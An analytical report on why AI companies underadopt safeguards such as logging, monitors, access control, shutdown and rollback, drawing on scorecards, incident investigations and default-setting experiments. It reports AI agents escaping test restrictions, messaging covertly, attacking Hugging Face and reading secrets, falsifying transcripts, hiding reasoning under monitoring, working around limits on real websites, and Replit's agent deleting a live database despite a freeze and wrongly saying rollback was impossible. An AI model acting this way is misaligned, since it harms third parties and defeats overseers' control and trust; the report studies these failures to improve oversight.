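A 2025 study scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed about keeping eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which they signed from 2023 onwards. Scores ranged from 13% to 83%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had the six highest scores, all of at least 60%. Companies that signed early also tended to score higher. The study does not show that forum membership made companies more careful, because the members include some of the world's largest technology companies, which can afford staff to write disclosures.

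The companies did worst on their commitment to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so this commitment depends heavily on access control. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%.

It is very unlikely that 11 companies, including Apple, IBM and Nvidia, had no access control over their own models. Some may have thought that describing their defences would help a thief. Others may have had little to protect. Meta and Stability AI, for example, had published the weights of their best-known models, though the commitment still covered their unreleased weights. The zeros are therefore good evidence that the companies did not disclose safeguards, but only weak evidence that they had none.

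In October 2026, the White House and several leading AI companies released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a step toward self-regulation but said it left other questions unanswered. As with earlier promises, outsiders will be able to tell whether the signatories keep their word only if the signatories publish enough evidence.

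*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined the documents in which twelve companies set out how they will manage severe risks. The frameworks scored between 8% and 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many set their limits with unmeasurable words such as "severe" or "acceptable", so outsiders would struggle to establish that a company has broken its own rule.

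Most of the companies also scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Their frameworks focus on hazards chosen in advance, such as help with biological weapons or hacking. This resembles the earlier budgeting problem, in which each team considers only its own hazard. A framework built around a fixed list of hazards has no obvious place for a log or a stop button that would be useful against all of them. The company may still have both, because engineers often install them as ordinary computer security.

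### How far the scores agree

The assessments broadly agree about which companies do best. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead the Future of Life Institute's index and were all in the top six for the White House commitments. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the graders read many of the same public documents. If one company describes its safeguards unusually well, every grader will overrate it.

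The assessments differ on how good the companies are in absolute terms. Meta scored at least 60% on the White House commitments but earned only a D+ on the index, and no company exceeded 34% for its safety framework. The standards differ more than the findings do. The White House study measured whether companies had kept their commitments, whereas the framework study included practices that many had never promised, such as stating a measurable limit on risk. Percentages from different assessments therefore cannot be compared, and none of them measures the share of safeguards that a company has in place.

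The assessments agree most clearly that companies are poorly prepared for losing control of a model. Guidelight found containment plans weak, the index gave no company more than a D+ for existential safety, and the framework study found measures against loss of control badly underdeveloped. Instead of such measures, companies usually described research they hoped to do.

Research is a reasonable response to part of the problem, since nobody yet has a reliable way to tell whether a capable model is hiding its aims. But a company can decide without further research who may take a model offline, which credentials that person revokes first and what evidence is enough to justify acting. If companies do lack such plans, this is the most plausible case of underadoption in the scorecards, because writing and rehearsing a plan should cost little compared with training a model.

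### Missing safeguards or missing disclosure

Outside assessors can struggle to distinguish a company that lacks safeguards from one that hasn't disclosed them. The Future of Life Institute's *Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025), an evidence sheet from the index's previous edition, lists several companies with no public plan for monitoring and controlling their own models. One of them said in a survey that it had emergency measures for containing a safety incident quickly, though it had published no formal plan. A grader who relied only on public documents would have recorded nothing for that company. However, the institute had only the company's word, and "emergency measures" could mean anything from a rehearsed shutdown to a contact list.

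A grader can infer less from a company's silence about a safeguard when companies that have it rarely disclose it. Suppose half of all developers have a containment plan, and 40% of those publish it. Among 100 developers, 20 would publish a plan, 30 would keep one private, and 50 would have none. A developer with no published plan would still have a 37.5% chance of having one. If 90% of those with plans published them, that chance would fall to about 9%. Silence is therefore fairly good evidence that a company lacks a safeguard of the kind companies like to advertise, but poor evidence that it lacks one they prefer to keep private, which probably includes security for model weights.

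METR's October review is the best check on whether public evidence makes a company look better than it is. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developer did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It also judged that Anthropic's risk report fell well short of what was needed to confidently rule out misalignment.

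The company that METR criticized has the highest grade on the Future of Life Institute's index. The two judgements are compatible, because the index compares companies with each other, while METR assessed whether one company's evidence supported its claim. But if a company with a B+ for information sharing had weaker monitoring than it appeared to have, graders cannot assume that undisclosed facts would usually raise a score. One review of one company does not show how often public documents give too favourable an impression.

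Companies that have safeguards also do not always use them. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters at a briefing that companies had often not deployed safeguards on models running inside their own laboratories. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic has acknowledged that its models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when those models hacked three companies during tests.

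A company testing whether a model could carry out a cyberattack can sensibly turn off a filter that would block every attempt, because the test would otherwise reveal little. But that reason does not justify turning off a monitor that only watches and alerts staff, since it need not interfere with the test. Chan did not say which incidents he thought the missing safeguards had contributed to, and his remarks do not establish how common the practice is.

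A scorecard can easily miss such partial coverage, because the same company could deserve a high mark for its public chatbot and a low one for its internal research. This difference has become more important as models have improved. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute warned that progress had outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, particularly because risks were now emerging while models were still in development. The institute, a British government body, has tested such models for three years.

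### What outsiders are allowed to see

Financial auditors have to test a company's controls directly, while most graders of AI companies do something closer to checking whether a company's documentation is complete. Researchers who have proposed a system of audits for AI developers argue that even the best current outside assessments lack features that are standard elsewhere, especially extensive use of non-public information. They suggest four levels of assurance, ranging from an audit of particular systems over a limited time to continuous checking designed to work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor.

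Some companies give outsiders more access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, drew on non-public information from four companies, which shows that confidentiality need not prevent outside review. But companies that agree to a review may be more confident in their safeguards than those that refuse, so the results may not apply to the rest of the industry.

Testing a finished model cannot replace inspecting the company. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) found that outside researchers often share a single connection to a new model, face usage caps, and run out of time before its release. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models were also cheating more and learning to recognize tests. Even with unlimited access to the model, testers would learn only how it behaves. They could not learn whether the company stores its logs securely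 or whether the overnight on-call engineer has authority to stop a training run.

Even a small inspection could be useful. An auditor might choose ten agents at random from a company's internal list, ask for a complete record of what each did the day before, and then ask staff to stop one of them. This would take a few days. The auditor could publish how many records were complete and how long the stop took, while the company kept the details confidential. Ten agents would be too few to estimate a small failure rate, but if the company had logs for only 70% of its agents, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of the ten lacked a record.

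### Why companies avoid specific promises

A company's specific promises can be used against it. The law firm Cooley (2026) warned clients that several American states now require companies to publish documents such as safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. If these conflict with what a company tells investors or customers, the company can face claims under the AI laws as well as securities, fraud or consumer protection law. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping the required documents vague.

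Suppose a developer publishes a policy of suspending an agent within an hour of any severe alert. It gets 50 such alerts a year and misses the deadline once. That miss contradicts a public statement, which a lawyer can quote. A rival that promises only a "timely" response can take six hours every time without contradicting its policy. The first developer has a much better safeguard but greater legal exposure. Its lawyers may well advise it to delete the deadline from the public version of the policy, and it would then score lower on the next scorecard.

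Concern for reputation can also discourage companies from committing to safeguards. The Future of Life Institute publishes its index partly to pressure companies by making their practices easy to compare. This gives companies a reason to disclose good practices, but it also makes withdrawing a promise embarrassing. A company that pledged something in 2023 and dropped it in 2026 gets worse press than one that never pledged anything. An executive who expects the technology to change every few months may reasonably decide not to commit the company to a rule for the next three years.

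Vague language can also hide the absence of a safeguard, and outsiders cannot tell from a company's documents whether it is cautious or negligent. Publishing results would help more than publishing promises. For example, a developer could report that it had 50 severe alerts last year and suspended the agent within an hour in 49 cases. It would still be liable if the figures were false, but it would not be guaranteeing the same performance next year.

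### Organizations that deploy agents

Much less is known about the banks, retailers and other organizations that use AI agents. The AI Agent Index covers what suppliers offer, but a customer may never have tried the stop function or decided who is allowed to use it. If an agent has no documented stop option, the obstacle may be the product itself, and advising the customer to be more careful would achieve little unless they could change suppliers or cut off the agent's access another way.

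The British government's survey of AI customers found that 24% of businesses using or considering AI had AI security practices. The question did not distinguish between a business that had banned staff from pasting customer data into a chatbot and one that logged every action of an agent with access to its bank account. The figure suggests that many businesses have not reached the point of choosing among safeguards, but it does not show how many keep logs or could stop an agent.

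A better survey would cover only organizations that already run agents, and its questions would be about past events. A manager who has never checked could confidently answer yes to "Could you stop all your AI agents today?", but would find it harder to answer "When did you last stop one, and how long did it take?" without having done it.

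## Investigations of AI incidents where a safeguard was missing

An incident investigation can establish facts that a scorecard can't, such as who saw an alert and what they did next. The best-documented AI case is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had most of the relevant safeguards somewhere in the company, but either it had not extended them to the tests that went wrong or its staff did not use them when they had reason to. Incidents at Anthropic, Replit and the testing company Irregular exposed other gaps. Companies wrote most of these accounts about their own failures, so the accounts are better evidence of which safeguards were missing than of why.

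### Missed warnings at OpenAI

Each agent in OpenAI's hacking tests was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but agents had been getting around similar limits during training since May. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent exchanging messages with others through a shared software store and saw agents going online without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant these messages were, so the team's observation had evidently not reached them in a useful form.

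OpenAI reports that responders to the June 27 alert found agents using the store to send messages and move through the network. The on-call staff therefore understood much of what was happening when they advised that the test could continue. Their reasons are not public, and a critical commentary, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, points out that the company's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning.

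The advice may have been less careless than it now looks. If responders get 100 similar alerts a year and stopping a test costs $50,000 in delays, stopping every time would cost $5 million a year. That is worthwhile if it prevents one incident that costs more. But responders who had seen dozens of harmless alerts could easily have got used to letting tests run.

On July 4, the agents' heavy use of the software store knocked it offline. Responders found the next day that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known weakness and had a rebuilt store running within about six hours. Many research agents had been sharing a single credential, which OpenAI removed during the repair. The tests restarted on July 7, and agents regained internet access on July 8.

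This quick repair fixed one piece of software but did not establish whether agents that had got past one restriction would also get past the next. A more cautious response would have kept the tests paused until someone had answered that question. Knight Capital had dealt with its 2011 loss in a similarly narrow way.

The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI discovered its involvement only after agents also attacked its own systems and set off an alert on July 19.

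That alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, these included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. If staff had paused the tests within 30 minutes of the alert, the tests would have stopped about two hours before the agents read the secrets. But responders only later connected the alert to the hacking tests, so at first they might not have known what to pause.

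Stopping the model altogether took much longer. By July 23, OpenAI believed it had shut down every use of the model family responsible, but it found another version still running on July 29. A shutdown mechanism therefore also depends on an accurate list of where each model is running, which a company can prepare in advance.

OpenAI kept extensive records. METR and the research group Redwood Research later examined more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work. These logs helped investigators reconstruct the incident but did not help OpenAI prevent it, because no monitor was checking the agents' reasoning at the time.

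METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimated that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different records, but either way, a company should also record an agent's actions somewhere the agent cannot change them.

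### Why the monitors were off

OpenAI runs these tests with reduced safeguards to find out the most a model can do before deciding how to protect the released version. That justifies turning off its filters but not its monitors, as the previous section explained. OpenAI says the monitors were missing because it had historically focused on its employees' use of coding agents rather than on research work. This account fits inertia better than a considered judgement that monitoring the tests was not worth the expense.

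OpenAI also had the technology. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI handled another internal model, built to work for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model got around restrictions and posted its results on a public website. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that follows the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause its work. It restored limited access several weeks before July 20. So at about the time OpenAI restarted unmonitored hacking tests, another part of the company had a monitor that could pause an agent.

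OpenAI also had tools that could have reduced the danger. When it later ran the hacking test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. But such instructions might hide what a model could do for a determined attacker, so there is less reason to use them in these tests than to use a monitor.

The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that a newer form of monitoring, which checks a model's internal signals as it generates each piece of text, requires about 20% more computing. At that rate, monitoring ten weeks of training would take as much extra computing as two weeks of unmonitored training, which is about how long OpenAI paused after the incident.

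Monitoring only the hacking tests would have taken less computing. If the tests used a tenth as much computing as the paused training, two weeks of lost training would equal almost two years of monitoring, so monitoring the tests would be worthwhile if it prevented one such pause every two years. This calculation overstates the benefit of monitoring because OpenAI paused partly over concerns about an upcoming model and could have used some of the idle computers for other work. But it leaves out the harm to Hugging Face and months of repairs by OpenAI's engineers. This looks like underadoption from society's point of view, and quite possibly from OpenAI's too, although nobody could have precisely estimated the chance of such an incident beforehand.

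### Warnings from employees

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reported that, months before the break-in, two employees emailed OpenAI's top executives to warn that the monitoring of tests of the newest models was too weak. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees say the company took no extra precautions.

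OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), a Chinese account of the Times story. He acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve its safety practices faster and said it had slowed some development to strengthen research and testing.

The emails are the most direct evidence in these cases that pressure to release a model can prevent a safeguard from being adopted. The reporters saw the emails but relied on the employees for the claim that nothing changed. The employees had also identified in advance a safeguard that turned out to be missing in July. Cheaper assessment would not have helped much, because two experts had already given executives theirs for free.

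The release schedule does not fully explain what happened in July. Jackson and Ford report that 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased model, which OpenAI says it never intended to release. The tests also included GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, so a deadline may still have affected them. The strength of this evidence also depends on how much delay the monitoring would have caused, because refusing a safeguard that takes a day to set up is much harder to defend than refusing one that takes three months.

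Employees had also complained about access control, some of them before ChatGPT came out in 2022. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with the company's practices, who said OpenAI kept most of its code in one place, so anyone with access could read technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some staff concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work separately, under strict access controls, and that the shared code does not include model weights.

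If OpenAI's description is accurate, this is partial coverage. Broad access lets engineers reuse one another's work. The volume of code may once have protected it, because an intruder would have struggled to find anything useful. AI agents can now search the code quickly, so the same broad access that was reasonable in 2022 may now be dangerous.

Adding a missing safeguard late takes a lot of work. According to one of AsiaOne's sources, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security in August 2026. Restricting each new project from the start would probably have disrupted the company less, though it would have slowed engineers down at the time.

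Employees may also be reluctant to give warnings. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that three dismissed workers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information. Even if OpenAI is right, colleagues who believe the workers may keep quiet when they notice a missing safeguard.

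### OpenAI's new rules

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its more capable Astra models, the rule covers every use with tools. The monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour.

The pausing rule described earlier reverses the burden of proof. On June 27, a responder had to conclude that the activity was serious enough to stop. Now, responders to the most severe alerts must show that the alert is false for the activity to continue. The June alert was real, so the rule would have required a pause if the monitor had graded it as severe. With the two 30-minute limits combined, dangerous activity might continue for about an hour. OpenAI is also building a system to stop tests automatically if nobody answers the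 page, and is setting clearer rules on who may restart them.

According to 凤凰网, OpenAI disclosed in September that its new safeguards had not stopped its latest model from reaching the internet. A review then found earlier unauthorized access that nobody had noticed. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced model and decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Its willingness to pause had therefore improved more clearly than its ability to contain models.

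Monitoring written reasoning may also become less effective. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) noted in a letter about the incident that OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra "less monitorable" when it launched the model in September. Astra also showed signs of hiding its reasoning when aware of being monitored. The newer monitors may help because they read a model's internal signals instead of relying on what it writes. But OpenAI's finding that its current monitors would have caught the July agents does not show that they would catch Astra.

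### A shared supplier and real websites

OpenAI ran the Hugging Face tests itself, but a supplier's tests can have similar gaps. In May 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organizations' systems during hacking tests by Irregular, a company that tests AI models. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed all four companies had disclosed the same problem. OpenAI attributed its own incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular. The test systems had live internet access, although the models had been told they were in a simulation.

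A network block, a form of access control, was therefore missing. Someone could have discovered this in minutes by trying to open a public website from inside a test system. Because Irregular served all four developers, a check by any one of the five companies might have protected the rest. As with Microsoft's security logs, each company would have received only part of the total benefit, so it had less reason to check. But such a quick check would have been worthwhile even for one company, so more likely each assumed another had done it.

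The developers also did not learn what had happened until late July, roughly two months after the tests, when Irregular told them. They then informed the public separately over seven weeks. A routine review of where the models had connected could have found the problem much earlier. The three hacks that Anthropic's models carried out without the usual monitoring appear to be among these incidents.

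Anthropic reported other failures on October 9, 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, during tests and everyday work inside the company. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the effects as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal tests.

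In July, a small Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the mistake, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026). Anthropic must have kept some record of the action to trace it, so the weakness was probably in checking the logs rather than in keeping them. Anthropic may have spent part of the two months confirming what had happened.

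The harm was tiny compared with the damage at Hugging Face, which may be partly why Anthropic took so long to find it. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own servers and announced it, but a police department that discards a false tip as spam has no reason to look for its source. Companies that rely on complaints from outsiders will therefore miss many small failures, including some that could have warned them of larger ones.

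Suspending internet access everywhere makes some tests less realistic because they need live websites, so Anthropic may learn less about how Claude behaves in ordinary use. Allowing access to a short list of approved sites might keep most of the benefit, but someone would have to maintain the list.

### Replit's deleted database

The Replit case is the clearest test of rollback. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which writes and runs software from a user's instructions. After he told the agent to make no more changes, it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives.

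Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, and Replit had nothing to enforce it. The agent could change the live database as easily as a test copy. Replit lacked the access controls that software companies commonly use to separate the two, which keep a mistake during development from damaging the data customers depend on.

The agent told Lemkin that it could not restore the database, but he tried a rollback anyway and it worked. A less persistent customer might have believed the agent and lost the data for good. A product should therefore show customers their recovery options directly, so that they don't have to rely on the agent that made the mistake.

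Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the deletion should never have been possible. Within days, the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones. It also promoted its one-click restore and started work on a mode for discussing a plan with the agent without changing anything. The speed of the first change suggests separation was not especially hard to build, and one change by Replit could protect customers who would never have thought to ask for it. Masad's announcement does not show how many deletions the change has prevented.

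OpenAI's long-running model posted a new training method in a public competition. Staff quickly took the post down, but several competitors had already copied the method, which rollback could not undo.

### Which safeguards failed

The table classifies each failure by safeguard and by whether that safeguard was absent, partly applied or ignored. It counts monitors as logging because they read the record of what an agent is doing.

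| Case | Safeguard | State | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Logging | Partly applied | Monitors ran elsewhere but not on these tests |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Access control | Partly applied | Internet limits existed, but many agents shared one credential |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Shutdown mechanism | Ignored | Staff investigated a real alert and let the test continue |
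| OpenAI, internal code | Access control | Partly applied | Strict limits on much of the most sensitive work, broad access to other projects |
| Irregular | Access control | Absent | Test systems had live internet access |
| Anthropic, websites | Access control | Partly applied | Claude could work around restrictions |
| Anthropic, websites | Logging | Partly applied | Detecting and reporting a false tip took two months |
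| Replit | Access control | Absent | The agent could delete live data |
| Replit | Rollback | Ignored | It worked, but the agent said it was unavailable |

Some of these labels are debatable. A shutdown mechanism, as defined earlier, needs someone with the authority to use it. If, on June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff could only advise and nobody else was responsible for the decision, the mechanism was absent rather than ignored. OpenAI promised clearer rules about who can stop a test, which suggests this was at least partly true. Replit's rollback could also count as partly applied, because the company had built it without making sure customers knew about it.

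Partial coverage is the most common state in the table. If that is typical of AI developers, many could improve by extending their existing tools to internal tests. Giving responders authority to stop a test would also take few resources.

But companies with no safeguards at all are probably missing from the table. A company that keeps no logs may never learn that its agent sent a false tip, and so never report it. Developers with good records will also look worse than they should, because they can find and describe their own mistakes.

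### What case reports can show

Investigators usually start from a failure, which makes missing safeguards look more dangerous than they are. Suppose developers run 1,000 tests a year without monitors, and two end in a break-in. An investigator who studies only those two will find a missing monitor both times, even though the other 998 tests also had no monitor and caused no harm. To measure how much monitors help, the investigator would also need to know how often monitored tests end in a break-in.

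OpenAI's long-running model is a useful comparison because staff noticed the problem, paused access and later restored it. But OpenAI chose to publish that example, and the two cases differed in more than monitoring. Employees were making limited use of the long-running model, while the other agents were trying to solve hacking tasks, some of them apparently impossible. The comparison makes it plausible that monitoring and an early pause prevent serious harm, but it can't show how often they do.

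Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. A reader who knows about July 11 can spot the late May observation immediately, but staff at the time had to pick it out from everything else happening in a large research system. OpenAI's estimate of how early its monitors would have paged staff also benefits from hindsight.

Case reports can also make one mistake look like several. The four developers made separate announcements about Irregular's tests, but all four came from the same problem at one supplier. The announcements are better evidence that developers share suppliers than that each developer's own containment is weak.

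Companies have reasons to be selective about what they disclose of their own failures. A company that expects lawsuits will find it easier to describe a technical gap it has closed than a manager's decision to accept a risk. OpenAI's technical report covers the missed alerts in detail, but it was The New York Times that revealed the two employees' emails. Companies do sometimes publish facts that make them look bad, and those admissions are fairly credible. For example, OpenAI gained nothing obvious by disclosing that its staff had let the June test continue.

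METR's investigation is the main outside check on OpenAI's account, but it covered what the agents did rather than how the company responded. Three people worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI limited their scope to June 26 through July 13, and nearly all the transcripts they reviewed were from July 7 or later. The investigation did not cover the late May observation, the July 19 response, or OpenAI's own investigation and planned changes. METR therefore could not confirm that OpenAI's monitors would have caught the agents, or explain why staff let the June test continue.

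The investigators also had far more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents they described as often unreliable. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) notes that one of OpenAI's own models, which had taken part in the attack, did much of this work. The investigators received the fuller data only on their last visit, and it greatly changed their understanding of what the agents in the attack were trying to do. They never had access to the unreleased model behind most of the activity.

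METR accepted no payment, but OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of free model use. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the report notes it. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected its editing and redaction decisions. A harsher investigator might have published more criticism, at the risk of not being invited again.

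An investigator with legal powers could examine an incident without being invited. Several state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve internal documents, according to Axios, and in November 2026 California sued the company over the attack. Those documents could show whether anyone estimated the cost of monitoring the tests, and whether the staff on call on June 27 believed they had the authority to stop one.

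## Trials and natural experiments on raising adoption

Incident reports can identify missing safeguards, but to learn what would have persuaded an organization to adopt them, researchers have to compare people or organizations that received a remedy with similar ones that did not. Turning protection on by default has the best record among nudges, and inspector visits have the best record among remedies tested on organizations. Letters and reminders do much less, and a well-known voluntary code appears to have had no effect. None of the comparisons involved an AI developer, and several of the most cited ones involved only individuals.

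### Restating a yearly risk

One of the cheapest nudges changes only the period over which a seller states the odds. A homeowner with a 1% chance of a flood each year has a 99% chance of staying dry that year. If each year's chance is independent, the chance of staying dry for 30 years, the length of a typical American mortgage, is

0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

The chance of at least one flood in that time is therefore about 26%. The sum is easy to get wrong. A policy brief on Meyer and Kunreuther's *The Ostrich Paradox* (2017) gives "a greater than 1-in-4 chance" over 25 years, but it takes 29 years to reach 1 in 4. Kunreuther gave the correct figure, more than 1 in 5, in Penn Today's *Why don't we better prepare for disasters?*

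Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther tested this nudge in six experiments with real money at stake, and participants bought more insurance when they saw the odds over a longer period. The effect stayed about the same size after a few rounds without a loss, even though people with experience of a risk often ignore stated odds. Very long periods worked less well than the larger percentages would suggest, because participants became less sensitive to the size of the probability.

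Wharton's *Leveraging Behavioral Science to Close the Flood Insurance Gap* describes a separate experiment in which people gave flood risk more attention when it was stated over a longer period and alongside vivid examples. Both sets of results come from individuals' decisions in a study. Nobody has shown that homeowners who see the 26% figure once will still be paying premiums five years later.

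The nudge can also mislead buyers. Insurance at $600 a year costs $18,000 over 30 years, so a seller who quotes the 30-year risk of 26% next to one year's premium makes the policy look like a better deal than it is. A fair version states the risk and the price over the same period.

Thirty years is too long a period to use for an AI agent that its owner will replace within a year. A company could instead add up the risk across its agents. If it runs 200 agents, and each has a 1-in-2,000 chance of a serious failure in any month, the chance of at least one failure within a year is about 70%, assuming failures are independent. Agents built on the same model may well fail together, which would lower the chance of at least one failure but might leave the company dealing with many at once.

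### Defaults in insurance

Two American states created an early natural experiment on defaults when they changed their car insurance rules. New Jersey's standard policy left out the right to sue for pain and suffering after an accident, and drivers could pay extra to add it. Pennsylvania's standard policy included the right, and drivers could give it up for a discount. About 20% of New Jersey drivers bought the right, while about 75% of Pennsylvania drivers kept it. In *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993) used insurance markets such as these to argue that biases they had found in hypothetical choices also affect real purchases. Drivers in the two states may have differed in other ways, but such differences seem unlikely to explain a 55-point gap.

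The best field evidence on floods comes from a private American insurer that sold a $35-a-year supplement called FloodReady, which paid up to $10,000 towards rebuilding a flooded house with water-resistant materials. Conell-Price, Kousky and Kunreuther (2022), in *Encouraging resiliency through autoenrollment in supplemental flood insurance coverage*, estimated that including the supplement in the policy by default raised the share of customers who bought it from 12% to 32%.

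A customer's region and application date, rather than chance, determined who got the default (Conell-Price, 2021, *Encouraging Resiliency With Auto-Enrollment in Supplemental Flood Insurance Coverage*). The researchers therefore also used a year of earlier data, when customers everywhere had to opt in, to allow for differences between regions and over time. Purchases were similar in the two regions until the default was introduced and then jumped, so the default very probably caused the increase.

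More than two-thirds of the customers still removed the supplement. They had an opportunity to refuse it while filling in the application, and a reason to, because they could see how much it would add to their bill. The study tracked purchases for nine months and did not measure how many customers kept the supplement at renewal.

Defaults may have less effect on people who have experience of the risk or of insuring against it. Robinson, Botzen and colleagues (2021), in *Default options and insurance demand*, asked 1,187 homeowners in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom to choose a policy in a survey. Making flood cover the default raised the share choosing it by 17 to 18 percentage points among the Dutch, few of whom had ever bought flood insurance or suffered a flood. It had no overall effect among the British, but it did work on those who were especially risk-averse and those who reported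 no experience of floods or flood insurance.

The British answers are an unreliable measure of experience. Only 39% of the British homeowners said they had flood insurance, although about 95% of the country's homeowners have it as part of their ordinary home policy. But other research that Robinson and colleagues review suggests the same thing. In one experiment, a default had no effect on whether environmental economists at a conference paid to offset their carbon emissions. In another, the effect of a default on health-insurance choices faded as participants repeated the choice.

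These results suggest that an office manager setting up their first AI agent is likely to keep the default. Defaults may have less effect on a security engineer who already has firm opinions about permissions.

### Automatic enrolment in multi-factor authentication

Microsoft tried several ways, one after another, to get organizations to use multi-factor authentication, and described the results in 2023. The percentages in the table are shares of monthly users of Microsoft's business login service.

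| Step | Use afterwards |
|---|---|
| Promotion and a paid product, to 2017 | 0.7% |
| Free for every customer, 2018 | 1.8% a year later |
| On by default for new customers, 2019 onwards | More than 25% |
| Default extended to existing customers, 2022 onwards | Just over 37% |

Microsoft dropped the charge about a year before it changed the default, so the two effects are easier to separate here than with its security logs. Dropping the charge added 1.1 points. The new default and the shift to home working during the pandemic together added more than 23.

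Microsoft had no comparison group, so it cannot say how much of the rise came from the pandemic. Its starting figure is also uncertain. Alex Weinert, then its director of identity security, wrote in *Introducing security defaults* (2020) that, by the most optimistic measure, about 9% of organizations' users ever encountered multi-factor authentication. That count probably includes people who used it only once, which would make it higher than a monthly count. Even if the true starting figure was 9%, use had roughly quadrupled by 2023.

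More than 80% of new Microsoft customers left the default safeguard on, as did more than 94% of the existing customers who received it. The second figure comes from a favorable group. Weinert (2022), in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*, explained that Microsoft started with customers who had never changed their security settings and had no old software that the new rules would block. Their administrators got an email and a prompt at login, and could opt out or postpone the change for up to 14 days. If they did nothing, they got the safeguard. Many of these organizations had no IT team, so few were likely to have strong views about it.

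Organizations that opt out of a default may still be protected in other ways. By January 2020, a few hundred of the first 65,000 or so organizations with the default had turned it off, mostly to use Microsoft's more flexible controls.

Few administrators switched the default off, which is some evidence against the idea that organizations had refused multi-factor authentication because of hidden drawbacks. A second login step interrupts every employee, and an administrator who gets enough complaints has a good reason to remove it. This evidence is weaker than what the trial of free logging suggested earlier would provide, because Microsoft's customers never had to actively choose to keep the default.

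Microsoft reports that organizations using the default have 80% fewer account break-ins than those without it. This probably overstates the benefit, because customers who avoid the default may run older software or attract more attackers, and either would raise their rate of break-ins.

Google has similar figures for individuals. *Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022) reported that Google had automatically enrolled more than 150 million people in two-step verification and that break-ins had fallen by 50% among them. SC Media's *Google mandatory two step verification cut compromises in half* instead describes the result as a comparison with accounts that Google had not enrolled. If SC Media is right, part of the difference may come from the choice of accounts, because Google began with people who had already supplied a backup way to prove their identity, and they may be more careful than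 average.

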